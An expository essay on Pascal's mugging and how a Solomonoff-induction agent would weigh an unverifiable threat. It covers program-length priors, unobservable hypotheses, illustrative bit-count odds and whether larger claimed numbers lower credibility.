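# Solomonoff induction and Pascal's mugging: weighing a mugger's claim against the motive to lie

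## The mugger's offer and the agent who hears it

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory and epistemology. A stranger demands a small payment and backs the demand with a threat or promise of enormous but finite size that the listener cannot check. Most people would walk away. An agent that weighs every outcome by its probability may be unable to refuse, because the stranger can name a number so large that even a minute probability, multiplied by it, outweighs the payment. The puzzle is sharpest for an agent that takes its starting probabilities from Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of prediction from the 1960s. Under this theory, hypotheses with short descriptions start out more probable than hypotheses with long ones, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

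### The threat of 2007 and the promise of 2009

The puzzle got its name from *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence. In the post, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to create 3^^^^3 simulated people on a Turing machine and kill them all. The Matrix is the simulated world of the 1999 film, and a Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Yudkowsky points out that for the short phrase about magic powers to be true, our world would have to be a computation inside a larger environment, that environment would need room for finite computations of any size, and the stranger would have to be in contact with an operator in that environment.

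The number is written in up-arrow notation, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth devised for integers too large to write with ordinary exponents. Each additional arrow means repeated use of the operation that has one fewer arrow.

- 3^3 is ordinary exponentiation: 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- 3^^3 is a tower of three threes: 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3^^^3 is 3^^(3^^3), a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 layers tall.
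- 3^^^^3 is 3^^^(3^^^3).

A tower of four threes already has about 3.6 trillion digits, and each further layer raises 3 to the power of the previous number. The known universe has about 10^80 atoms, far too few to write out 3^^^3 in base ten. The mugger's figure belongs to a sequence that starts with 3, in which each later term is a tower of threes whose height is the previous term. The second term is 7,625,597,484,987, the third is 3^^^3, and the mugger's figure is the term at position 3^^^3. From here on, N stands for the number of people he says he will kill.

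Two years later, *Pascal's mugging*, a three-page dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), turned the threat into a promise. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, meets a mugger who has forgotten his gun and instead offers to repay a multiple of the wallet's contents tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his promise at 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, which at that probability gives an expected repayment of twice what Pascal gives up. The wallet holds 10 livres, and Pascal replies that 1 in 1,000 might be fair for a repayment of 100 livres, but that the chance of getting 20,000 is much lower. He doubts that the man even has that much money.

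So the mugger changes the order of his questions and asks for Pascal's probabilities before he names a sum. He now claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can deliver any finite amount of utility. Pascal gives 1 in a quadrillion (10^15) that the powers exist, and 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^16) that the man both has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. The 10 livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, which the mugger calls 1 Util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would have an expected worth of 10^16 × 10^−16 = 1 Util, exactly what the 10 livres are worth to him. The mugger's final offer is 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which has an expected worth of 10^18 × 10^−16 = 100 Utils. Pascal hands over the wallet for an expected net gain of 99 Utils, which the mugger describes as "nearly 100 Utils".

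The arithmetic is right, and it depends on what Pascal has conceded. He has told the mugger that his utility function is unbounded, that a thousand happy days are worth a thousand times as much as one, and that he rejects risk aversion and any discounting of the future. He has also assigned the same probability to promises of every size, which he refused to do when the mugger was offering livres.

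Both stories take their name from Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God*, a believer receives an infinite reward if God exists and 250 units of value if not, while an unbeliever faces infinite punishment or 200 units. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is still infinity, so the 250 and the 200 make no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking, who called the wager "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory".

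Yudkowsky thinks Pascal's wager is easy to answer. For every god who rewards belief, you can imagine another who rewards disbelief, such as a "Professor God" who places only atheists in Heaven. Since infinities are all the same size in this kind of argument, they cancel. This reply works less easily against the muggers, because their offers are finite. Bostrom's mugger assures Pascal that his powers are "strictly finite", and Yudkowsky's mugger names a definite integer. Finite quantities cancel only if they are exactly equal, and with N at stake, a tiny difference between two tiny probabilities is enough to decide the matter.

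### From the mugger's words to a choice

A Bayesian agent begins with a probability for each hypothesis, its prior, and revises it in the light of evidence; the revised figure is the posterior. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive the usual form of Bayes' rule from the definition of conditional probability. For a hypothesis H and evidence E it reads:

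P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Write this down for two rival hypotheses A and B, divide one line by the other, and P(E) drops out. What remains is the odds form:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under hypothesis A than under hypothesis B. Suppose a neighbour says that the trains are on strike. Strikes happen on one day in a hundred, so the odds before she spoke were 1 to 99. She would mention a strike with probability 1/2 on a strike day, and with probability 1/1,000 on an ordinary day, by mistake or as a joke. The likelihood ratio is therefore 500, and the posterior odds are 500 to 99, or about 5 to 1. Her statement has raised the probability of a strike from 1% to roughly 83%. Testimony, including a mugger's, can greatly raise the probability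 of a claim, but only to the extent that the speaker would have been less likely to make the claim if it were false.

To decide what to do, the agent needs utilities as well as beliefs. Utilities are numbers that express how much it values each outcome. To find an action's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. The standard rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility. An agent for whom money measures utility would choose a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $10, because the gamble is worth $50 to it. Rathmanner and Hutter also give a medical example that is closer to the mugging. A test leaves a patient with a 10% chance of cancer. Missing a cancer counts as a loss of 1, and needless treatment as a loss of 0.01. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 from treating and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 from not treating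 (the treatise mistakenly gives 0.01 for the second figure, but the verdict is the same). The doctor should therefore act on the hypothesis that the patient has cancer even though it is probably false, and this conclusion is uncontroversial.

The mugger's victim does the same calculation with more extreme numbers. Let p be the posterior probability that the mugger can and will kill N people unless he is paid. Refusing then loses p × N lives in expectation, and paying costs five dollars. If the value of lives adds up without limit, the agent should pay as soon as p × N lives are worth more than five dollars. For N = 3^^^^3, the threshold for p is extremely close to zero. Rathmanner and Hutter justify maximising expected value on the grounds that the average result matches the expectation over arbitrarily many tries. This justification has some force for a doctor with many patients, but very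 little for someone who faces odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion only once.

Three hypotheses about the mugger carry most of the weight in what follows:

- Lie: he is an ordinary person without special powers who wants the money.
- Sincere threat: he has the power and will kill N people if, and only if, he is not paid.
- Reversed threat: he has the power and will kill N people if, and only if, he is paid.

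One of the first commenters under Yudkowsky's post observed that the mugger might also kill the people even after getting his five dollars, or spare them without it. If the people die whether or not he is paid, or live either way, their fate adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison and cannot favour paying or refusing. But the reversed threat, in which he kills them only if he is paid, counts against paying, and another early commenter argued that it cancels the sincere one.

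### Program length as probability

The sum needs priors, and Bayes' rule does not supply them. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes the Bayesian establishment's view that no prior is right for every purpose. On this view, a rational agent must have coherent probabilities and update them properly, but its prior remains an assumption that suits some circumstances and not others. Solomonoff induction is an attempt to provide one prior for every question, starting from a precise measure of simplicity.

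Take two strings of a thousand digits. One consists entirely of 9s, the other is random. The first has a complete description of some two dozen characters, "one thousand 9s in a row". The second has none much shorter than itself. ("A random thousand-digit number" is short, but it fits a vast number of strings and so does not describe this one.) To remove the vagueness of English, let a description be a computer program that prints the string and then stops. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest such program:

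K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is the reference machine, the universal computer used to measure program lengths. "Universal" means that it can simulate every other Turing machine, given a suitable program. A one-line loop can print the thousand 9s. A program that prints the random digits takes about 3,320 bits, because it has to contain the digits. The measure is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, although the American Ray Solomonoff had the idea first. According to the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff's publications received little attention until Kolmogorov began to refer to them in 1968.

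Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, used program length to set prior probabilities. A program of n bits receives the weight 2^−n, which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that takes ten bits more than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable, and one that takes a hundred bits more starts out about 10^30 times less probable. Solomonoff's presentation was not fully rigorous, and Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, gave it a rigorous mathematical basis around 1970.

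In the mugging, the relevant programs are those that would generate the agent's whole stream of observations. Rathmanner and Hutter call a statement like "The mugger is lying" a partial hypothesis, which stands for the set of all environments in which it is true. Its prior is the sum of the weights of the programs in that set, so it is at least the weight of the shortest one. Every computable hypothesis has some program and therefore a positive weight. This is deliberate. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes, so an agent must not rule anything out at the start if it is to learn. A Solomonoff reasoner therefore cannot treat the mugger's story as impossible, as a passer-by does.

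How much does all this depend on the choice of machine? If a program prints x on machine U, then a second universal machine V can print x too, by running the same program behind an interpreter for U. The shortest program on V is thus at most one interpreter longer than the shortest on U, and the same holds the other way round. This is the invariance theorem: for any two reference machines there is a constant c, which does not depend on x, such that

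|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The constant becomes negligible as strings get longer, but it can matter for a single string. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, however complicated, someone could build a universal machine on which its complexity is 1. They regard this as a "philosophical nuisance" that arises only with perverse machines, and they propose using only "natural" ones, for which a short interpreter exists, though they admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of natural. Sterkenburg takes the problem more seriously. If we fix the string first and then choose the two machines, the string's complexities on them can differ by any amount, and its probabilities by any ratio.

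A gap of c bits changes a prior by a factor of at most about 2^c, and that factor is fixed once the machine is fixed. A mugger who may choose his number can therefore always choose one large enough to outweigh it, so picking a better reference machine does not solve the problem. But a constant that is negligible next to N may still determine which of two hypotheses of nearly equal length gets the higher prior, and the sincere threat and the reversed threat are two such hypotheses.

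No actual agent could carry out these calculations. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for x, an agent would have to know what every shorter program does, including those that run for a very long time, and no general method can determine which of them will ever stop. Sterkenburg presents a short argument, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Given any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence of zeros and ones in which each bit is a value to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. Since the predictor is computable, the sequence is computable too, and the predictor never learns it. Solomonoff's predictor does learn all computable sequences, so it must be uncomputable. An agent can compute approximations that converge to its predictions, but can never know that the next approximation will be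 closer than the last.

Its advocates accept this and treat the prior as a standard for perfect reasoning from evidence. Sterkenburg does not think it qualifies as one. He concludes from Putnam's argument that universal prediction methods do not exist. He also doubts that the preference for short programs matters to the theory's main theorem, since the proof that the predictor converges requires only that every hypothesis in the class have positive weight. Pascal's mugging challenges the ideal in a different way, by considering what a reasoner who followed the prior would do.

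### A short program for a huge number

Yudkowsky begins by noting that the prior depends on a program's length, not on how long the program runs or how much memory it uses. A few lines of code can define the arrow operation and apply it to 3, so K(3^^^^3) is tiny, although no computer in the known universe could finish the calculation.

If the mugger instead names a number made of a thousand random digits, specifying it takes about 3,320 bits, which lowers the prior by a factor of roughly 10^1,000. The stake rises by about the same factor, so the two changes roughly cancel. The same holds for other numbers without structure, because larger ones need longer descriptions. The mugger's advantage comes entirely from large numbers with short descriptions. Going from 3^^^3 to 3^^^^3 adds one character to the threat. At eight bits per character, that makes the hypothesis perhaps 256 times less probable,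 while the number of victims grows by a factor that no ordinary notation can express.

The powers from outside the Matrix also take bits to specify. Yudkowsky thinks they take many more than the short English description suggests, because the program has to contain the machinery that the description leaves unstated. But these bits are needed only once, since the same larger environment, with room for finite computations of any size, works for every N. Yudkowsky asks the reader to write a decimal point, then as many zeros as the Bible is long, then a 1, and to multiply this fraction by 3^^^^3. The result is still, for all practical purposes, 3^^^^3. Such a fraction corresponds to a program of more than ten million bits, which is a generous allowance for specifying the powers. Even a tower of four threes, which has trillions of digits, would lose only a few million of them when multiplied by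 this fraction.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than hand over the five dollars, and he put the problem to his readers as an open one. He worried about an artificial intelligence that used some bounded version of Solomonoff induction. A person dismisses the mugger and acts on the most probable explanation, that he is after easy money, but a program that computes expected utilities would not do this unless someone designed it to. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not name the standard by which he judged the Solomonoff answer wrong.

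He could state the mechanism, which is that the utility at stake in a hypothesis can grow vastly faster than the hypothesis's length, and the prior penalises only length. An agent whose utilities have no upper limit will therefore pay, unless the size of the number, the mugger's motives or the reversed threat reduces the expected gain from paying by a factor comparable to N.

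## What the Solomonoff prior assigns to a claim that can never be checked

If the mugger is telling the truth and the listener does not pay, N people die in a computation outside the listener's world. The threat is unverifiable, because the listener will observe the same things whether it is true or false. Solomonoff devised his theory of induction to predict observations, so it is not obvious that an agent using it has any beliefs about people it can never observe.

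### Predicting the next observation

Treat everything the agent has observed so far as a single string of symbols, x. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, describes the kind of machine that gives this string a probability. It reads a program from an input tape, calculates on a work tape, and writes its results one symbol at a time on an output tape, where it can erase nothing. The program need not ever stop, since a stream of observations may have no end. The probability of x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x when coin flips supply the input:

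M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

(The sum leaves out programs that merely add idle bits to the end of one that already counts.) The probability that the next symbol is a is then a ratio:

M(a | x) = M(xa) / M(x)

Suppose only three programs print what the agent has seen so far. Program A is 3 bits long, and programs B and C are 5 bits each. Then M(x) = 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 6/32. If A and B print a 0 next and C prints a 1, the agent expects a 0 with probability (5/32) / (6/32) = 5/6. When the 0 arrives, C drops out of the sum permanently.

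Predictions of this kind come with a guarantee. Let α be the stream that the world actually produces, α_t its symbol at step t, α_<t everything before that symbol, and K the length of the shortest program for the whole stream. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, proves a limit on the total error of any Bayesian predictor that gave the true environment some positive weight at the start. For the weight 2^−K, as *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* also has it, the limit is

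Σ_t (1 − M(α_t | α_<t)) ≤ K ln 2

Each term on the left is the probability that the agent gave to something other than what happened. The proof takes three steps:

- Multiplying the probabilities of the successive symbols gives the probability of the whole string. This never falls below 2^−K, because the true program contributes that much to the sum at every stage.
- Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the total of −ln M(α_t | α_<t) is at most K ln 2.
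- For any probability u, 1 − u is at most −ln u, so the total error is no larger.

In a world whose program has 1,000 bits, the agent can assign a total of at most 693 units of probability to wrong symbols over an endless future. If there are only two symbols and the agent always bets on the likelier one, it guesses wrongly only when it gave the true symbol a probability of 1/2 or less. Each mistake therefore uses up at least half a unit, so the agent can make at most 1,386 mistakes. Leike gives the same limit as about 1.4 mistakes per bit of program. If the world contains chance, a similar limit, based on the complexity K of the true distribution, applies to the expected total of a squared distance between the agent's probabilities and the true ones. Solomonoff published the first such estimate, and *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls it "the key result justifying the use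 of Solomonoff prediction" for long sequences of low complexity.

### Programs with the same output

The guarantee concerns the next symbol and nothing else. In the predictive setting, Hutter writes, "we are not interested in identifying the true environment". Programs A and B show what this leaves open. Suppose that they go on printing the same symbols for ever. Once C has gone, the agent predicts every symbol correctly, whichever of the two is the true program. Its weights on the two never move. Both programs print exactly x, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds:

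w(A | x) / w(B | x) = w(A) / w(B) = 2^−3 / 2^−5 = 4

The agent gives A 80% and B 20% after the first surviving symbol, and these probabilities will be the same after 10^100 more symbols because no evidence distinguishes A from B.

Suppose the mugger had instead made a testable threat, that the moon would go dark at midnight unless he was paid. If he goes unpaid, the programs in which he is truthful and those in which he is lying can print the same symbols until midnight, which keeps the ratio of their weights fixed. At midnight, one group prints the wrong symbol and drops out of the sum. Postponing the date by a century would keep the ratio fixed for another century. The threat to the N people has no date on which an observation would eliminate one of the groups.

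If Solomonoff induction is only a method of prediction, the agent assigns no probability to the threat, which is different from assigning it a probability of zero. In Leike's formal set-up, a hypothesis is a set of infinite observation sequences. "All ravens are black" is the set of sequences in which no raven of another colour ever appears. It therefore has a probability, and in any computable world the agent's belief in it converges to the truth with probability one, as it does for every such set. "N people died outside this world" does not correspond to any set of sequences, because each sequence fits the statement and its denial equally well.

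The same thing happens when the agent can act. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) defines an environment as a function from the agent's actions to its perceptions. Its example of a suitable prior adds together the weights of all programs that compute the same function. The lie and the sincere threat can lead to the same perceptions whether the agent pays or refuses. They are then one hypothesis in this scheme, and the agent cannot compare their probabilities.

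### Weights on programs as beliefs

The mugging works only on an agent that distinguishes between such programs. In a footnote, Leike notes that people use the name "Solomonoff prior" both for M, which is a distribution over strings of observations, and for the weights on the hypotheses that M averages. He suggests that "Solomonoff mixture" might be a better name for M. An agent can use those weights only to make predictions, or it can also treat each program's weight as its degree of belief that the world runs on that program.

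An agent that does so has beliefs about unseen facts. A program may compute its output by simulating a whole universe, most of which stays on the work tape and never reaches the output. The probability of an unseen fact is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs whose workings include that fact. If someone dies unobserved in the workings of B but not in those of A, the agent gives the death a probability of 20%.

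This extension requires someone to decide which patterns on a work tape amount to a person and which amount to a killing, since the formula for M does not specify this. People may feel able to judge this for a simulation that resembles our universe, but a short program need not resemble anything familiar.

The error bound is the main mathematical argument for using the Solomonoff prior, but it concerns predictions, so it also gives no support to beliefs about things that no one will ever observe. For prediction, the choice of reference machine matters less and less as observations accumulate. According to Leike, it changes the limit on errors only by a constant, and the agent's predictions eventually succeed even on a terrible machine. But for programs with the same output, the effect of the choice is permanent. If A took 4 bits on some other machine and B took 3, the odds would be 2 to 1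 in favour of B instead of 4 to 1 in favour of A, and no observation would change them. Anyone who wants to defend beliefs about the unobservable has to appeal directly to simplicity and point to unseen things that it would be absurd to doubt.

### The photon and the demons

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, makes this case by imagining that he sends a photon towards one of the great voids between superclusters of galaxies. If the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the photon will eventually reach a point after which it can never affect him again, even in principle. Yudkowsky thinks it silly to suppose that the photon stops existing at that point. A universe in which it did would need an additional law to remove it, which would take more code. If the photon carries on, no more code is needed, because the equations already describe photons wherever they are.

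The same reasoning explains why a universe's size does not make it improbable. If the equations of physics fill a file of 100 bits, the hypothesis receives a penalty of 2^−100, and adding a billion galaxies that obey the same equations does not increase that penalty, because the extra memory they need does not affect the prior. One commenter objected that a simulation also needs the positions of all its particles, which are as much a part of the program as the laws. Another answered that the objection confused such data, which count in compressed form, with memory, which on Yudkowsky's view does not count. Yudkowsky had already said in the essay that if a model's predictions depend on the exact positions of its particles, those positions add to the penalty. The same rule helps the mugger, since a program that can create and kill one person needs only a loop and a short definition of N to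 do it N times.

Yudkowsky first thought he believed in the photon because its continued existence was the simpler story. On reflection, he preferred to distinguish the implied invisible from the additional invisible. He assigns a probability to a set of general laws, which an enormous amount of evidence supports. The photon's survival follows from those laws, so it must be at least as probable as they are. The philosopher Richard Swinburne had defended a similar inference decades earlier. He argued in *Cosmological Horizons* that we may use the laws of physics to work out how a galaxy evolves after it has passed out of sight, and assume that conditions beyond the horizon are broadly like those within it.

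An additional invisible has no such backing. Yudkowsky's example is the belief that the Flying Spaghetti Monster ate the photon, perhaps just this once. He first suggests not holding such beliefs, then corrects himself and says that additional invisibles should get their "unaltered prior probability". He doubts that anyone should bother keeping track of them.

One reader objected that if he took the universe to end where it could no longer affect him, he would expect exactly the same experiences as Yudkowsky, so there was nothing to argue about. In a note added to the essay, Yudkowsky considers a spaceship bound for a supercluster so remote that its crew will never be able to send a message back. Whether the colony is worth the effort depends on whether the colonists will still exist once they are out of reach. A commenter described a machine that tortures someone in a sealed box for fifty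 years and then destroys all the evidence. Yudkowsky's later essay *The Fabric of Real Things* argues that a statement can be meaningful and false even if nobody will ever be able to test it. Its example is the claim that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake.

The colony is the strongest of these cases because it involves a decision. Two people can agree on every observation they will ever make and still disagree about whether to launch the ship. An agent that cares about the colonists needs a probability that they exist, and a theory that only predicts observations cannot provide one. This is a good reason to treat weights on programs as beliefs, though not to trust their exact values. The argument that the colonists exist does not depend on those values, since well-tested laws imply that the ship continues to exist.

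The mugger's victims are an additional invisible. No tested law implies that a man in the street has contacts outside the universe, so nothing raises the victims' probability the way the evidence for physics raises the photon's. But they keep their prior probability, which is above zero. Yudkowsky saw the difficulty and gave his own example, in which undetectable demons are watching you and will torture 3^^^3 victims for a year, in a place you can never check, if you ever say the word "Niblick". He accepted that such exotic cases break his principle in theory, but he could not think of one in which it fails in human practice. Ignoring additional invisibles is harmless as long as little depends on them, but that habit gives no guidance to an agent that multiplies the probability of each one by the number of victims.

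### An agent that values only its own perceptions

Some agents would not care whether an uncheckable claim is true. The reinforcement-learning agents that Leike studies receive a numerical reward as part of each perception and try to collect as much of it as they can. De Blanc's theorem about unbounded utility also assumes that utility depends only on perceptions. He admits that this assumption is philosophically questionable, and likens it to supposing that a person cares about his perception of his family and friends but not about them.

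An agent that cares only about its own perceptions would refuse to give Yudkowsky's mugger five dollars, because the deaths of N people would change nothing it perceives. For the same reason, it would spend nothing on the colony ship and would leave the prisoner in the box, which are worse failures than losing five dollars. It would also still be vulnerable to a mugger who promised it something it would experience itself. Bostrom's mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which Pascal would live through. Programs in which those days arrive print different observations from programs in which they don't, but Pascal learns which kind he is in only after he has handed over his wallet.

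### The mugging in bits

For an agent that does care about unseen people and treats program weights as beliefs, the threat has a definite probability. The following figures are illustrative, since nobody can compute the real ones. They count the bits each hypothesis needs beyond the program for the ordinary world, which all three share.

| Hypothesis | Bits for the powers and the plan | Bits for the words | Total |
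|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Sincere threat | 500 | 5 | 505 |
| Reversed threat | 500 | 12 | 512 |

The ordinary world already contains people who want money, so the hypothesis that the man is lying only has to add that he makes this threat at this moment. The example treats that as a coincidence with a probability of about one in a million, or 2^−20. The other two hypotheses need 500 bits to describe a larger world outside ours, a man in contact with it, and his rule for when to kill.

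The probability of what a speaker says can appear either in the likelihood, where one would expect it, or in the length of a program, as in the column for the words. Suppose that a being with the power and intention to carry out the threat would use these words one time in 32. A program can represent this chance by reading five more bits from the input tape and letting them determine the speech. Only one of the 32 possible settings of those bits makes the being say what the agent heard, so the complete program for the agent's observations has 500 + 5 = 505 bits. In general, words with probability q add log₂(1/q) bits.

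The two ways of counting give the same weight. If the hypothesis is the being with its range of possible speeches, the weight is the prior times the likelihood, 2^−500 × 2^−5. If the hypothesis is the complete program, the prior is 2^−505 and the likelihood is 1. Leike cites a proof by Wood and colleagues that the equivalence holds for the theory as a whole, which means M can be defined either as a sum over programs, as above, or as a weighted average over environments that contain chance. An agent must not count the improbability of the speech twice. The reversed threat needs more bits for the same words because a being who intends to kill if he is paid has less reason to say that he will kill if he is not. The example supposes he would say so once in 4,096 times, which is 12 bits.

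The odds of the sincere threat against the lie are

2^−505 / 2^−20 = 2^−485 ≈ 1 / 10^146

These odds, 2^−485, are smaller by a factor of 10^66 than the chance of picking one marked atom at random from the known universe, which is about 1 in 10^80. If the agent refuses and the mugger walks off, the odds never change, because both programs continue to output the same observations. The agent cannot treat the absence of visible consequences as evidence that the mugger was bluffing, because there would be none even if he were sincere.

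Since the lie has nearly all the weight, the probability p that the threat is sincere is also about 10^−146. The expected loss from refusing is one life if N = 10^146 and ten thousand lives if N = 10^150. An agent that values a life at five million dollars would break even at N = 10^140. So for any N well above 10^146, the expected loss of life outweighs the five dollars, as long as the agent ignores the reversed threat. Such a number can have only about 150 digits, far fewer than even a tower of four threes has.

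A different reference machine would change the odds but not the decision. If translating programs between the two machines takes a 100-bit interpreter in each direction, the length of each hypothesis can change by up to 100 bits, and the difference in length between two hypotheses by up to 200. The odds could then be anywhere from 2^−285 to 2^−685 (about 1 in 10^86 to 1 in 10^206), and no observation would ever show which figure was right. For N = 3^^^^3, any odds in that range favour paying.

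The reversed threat would weigh against the sincere one, but at 512 bits it is 128 times less probable. The example also assigns 500 bits to the powers and the plan, however many people the mugger says he will kill. If the story became less credible in proportion to the number of victims, p × N would stop growing, and naming a larger number would not help him.

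## Whether a larger number makes the claim less probable

Many people expect the mugger's story to lose credibility faster than N grows. In the discussion under *Pascal's Mugging*, a commenter named Clough imagined a stranger who demands $5,000 and threatens to kill people otherwise. Clough would worry if the threat were to kill one person, very slightly less if it were ten, and about ten times less if it were a thousand, and would ignore a threat to kill a million. If worry here means probability times the number of deaths, the threat to a thousand people must be about 10,000 times less credible than the threat to one.

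Ordinary experience supports the idea that a larger number makes the claim less probable, up to a point. Many people could kill one person, few could kill a thousand, and hardly anyone could kill a million. But that is because weapons and opportunities are limited, and the mugger claims to need neither. Another commenter noted that, under the physics we know, the threat would be impossible because 3^^^^3 people would not fit into the part of the universe that anyone can ever affect, but conceded that it is unreasonable to assume that a world outside ours obeys our physics.

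Yudkowsky answered Clough with the example of the first nuclear physicists, who had to work out whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They could not skip the calculation by assuming that such a fire would kill too many people to be likely. A physical event does not become less likely because it would do more harm, and small causes can have vast effects, as the first self-copying molecule in the Earth's early seas did.

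He is right about events, but Clough was talking about threats, and people choose what to threaten. A huge number may be a sign that the speaker picked it to manipulate the listener. Another reader pointed out that anyone who can imagine a number like 3^^^^3 can also imagine a probability of 1/3^^^^3. Yudkowsky replied that an agent has to calculate its probabilities and cannot set them to whatever it likes. A calculation from program length gives nothing nearly so small.

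### The prior before the mugger speaks

The prior for exactly N deaths contains a factor of about 2^−K(N). This penalty offsets the larger stake if N has no pattern, but not if N has a short description. The values in the table are rough, and those for the two numbers with short descriptions are illustrative.

| N | K(N) in bits | Reduction of the prior, 2^−K(N) | N × reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
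| 150 random digits | 500 | 10^−150 | about 1 |
| 1,000 random digits | 3,320 | 10^−1,000 | about 1 |
| 10^1,000 | 30 | 10^−9 | 10^991 |
| 3^^^^3 | 30 | 10^−9 | practically 3^^^^3 |

Even the penalty on patternless numbers does little to lower the probability that at least N people will die, which is what matters to an agent that cares about lives. Most of that probability comes from simple numbers. The chance of at least 10^1,000 deaths falls by a factor of at most about 10^9, because the program for exactly 10^1,000 deaths alone contributes that much probability. In general, describing 10^k takes only a few more bits than describing k, which takes at most about 2 log₂ k bits. The prior for 10^k deaths therefore shrinks no faster than about 1/k², whereas a penalty of 1/N would shrink it as 10^−k. For any other penalty that a program can calculate and that goes to zero as N grows, a similar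 construction finds numbers whose prior shrinks more slowly than the penalty.

### The posterior after he has named the number

Once the mugger has spoken, N is part of what the agent has observed. Every program that is still in the running has to print his words, including the number. The program in which he is lying needs K(N) bits for this, and so does the program in which he is sincere. The sincere program can then use the same number again for the killing, at no extra cost. Write a for the remaining bits of the lie and b for those of the sincere threat:

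odds of sincere threat to lie = 2^−(b + K(N)) / 2^−(a + K(N)) = 2^−(b − a)

K(N) cancels, so the odds no longer depend on N. In the earlier example, the lie took 20 bits and the sincere threat took 505. If those figures cover everything except the number, and the mugger reads out 1,000 random digits, the totals become 3,340 and 3,825 bits. The difference is still 485 bits, so the odds are still about 1 in 10^146.

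A patternless number has a tiny prior, but that protects the agent only until the mugger reads the number aloud. With odds of 1 in 10^146, a random number of 1,000 digits gives an expected loss of more than 10^850 lives. The mugger can therefore create a huge expected loss without Knuth's arrows, by reciting a few hundred digits.

Could a cleverer liar's program make large claims less credible after all? It could not do so without limit. The agent can hear only one number at this point in the conversation, so the probabilities it gives to hearing each possible number add up to at most 1. A standard theorem of algorithmic information theory then applies, because a program can approximate these probabilities from below. It implies that the total weight of all programs that print the threat with the number N, whether the mugger is lying in them or not, is at most C × 2^−K(N), where C does not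 depend on N. The sincere program alone has weight 2^−(b + K(N)). Hence

P(sincere threat | the words with N) ≥ 2^−(b + K(N)) / (C × 2^−K(N)) = 2^−b / C

The right-hand side is a fixed lower bound. It may be extremely small, but N can exceed its reciprocal, and beyond that point the expected loss increases with N.

Two commenters in an online discussion of the mugging argued about this step, using a promise of N years of fun instead of a threat. One, an optimist about Solomonoff induction, pointed out that K(N) drops out once the agent has heard the offer. The other, a pessimist, agreed but could not see how this would help, since dividing by the probability of the offer makes the promised reward more probable. The optimist then wrote out the algebra. A world in which the mugger offers N years and delivers them needs a program for N plus a fixed program for offering and delivering. A world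 in which he merely offers them needs the program for N plus a fixed program for offering. The posterior depends only on the difference between the two fixed lengths, as above. The optimist considered this result absurd and argued that the program for a kept promise must grow faster than K(N), because Solomonoff proved that his predictor learns an accurate model of its environment.

The pessimist was right. The program whose existence the optimist denied reads N from its internal tape, prints the offer and waits for the agent's reply. If the agent accepts, it prints the word FUN N times. Its instructions are the same length for every N. This is consistent with Solomonoff's theorem, which limits the agent's total error over the history of one world, whereas the optimist was comparing many worlds, one for each N, at a single moment in each. An agent that gives a probability of 10^−146 to a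 promise that then fails adds 10^−146 to its total error, which the theorem limits to K ln 2, where K is the length of the program for its world. An unverifiable claim adds nothing to that total.

The pessimist also accepted that once every surviving program contains N, N years of fun become more probable even if the agent refuses to pay, so the agent has to consider what difference paying makes.

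### A bell curve for the value of actions

If the Solomonoff prior does not penalise size, one can add a rule that does. *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a post of 2010, proposes an "Anti-Mugging Axiom": whatever the agent knows, the product of an event's probability and its utility must stay within some limit. If an agent obeyed this rule, a mugger could not exploit the agent by naming ever larger numbers. But the rule gives no reason to think that large events are improbable.

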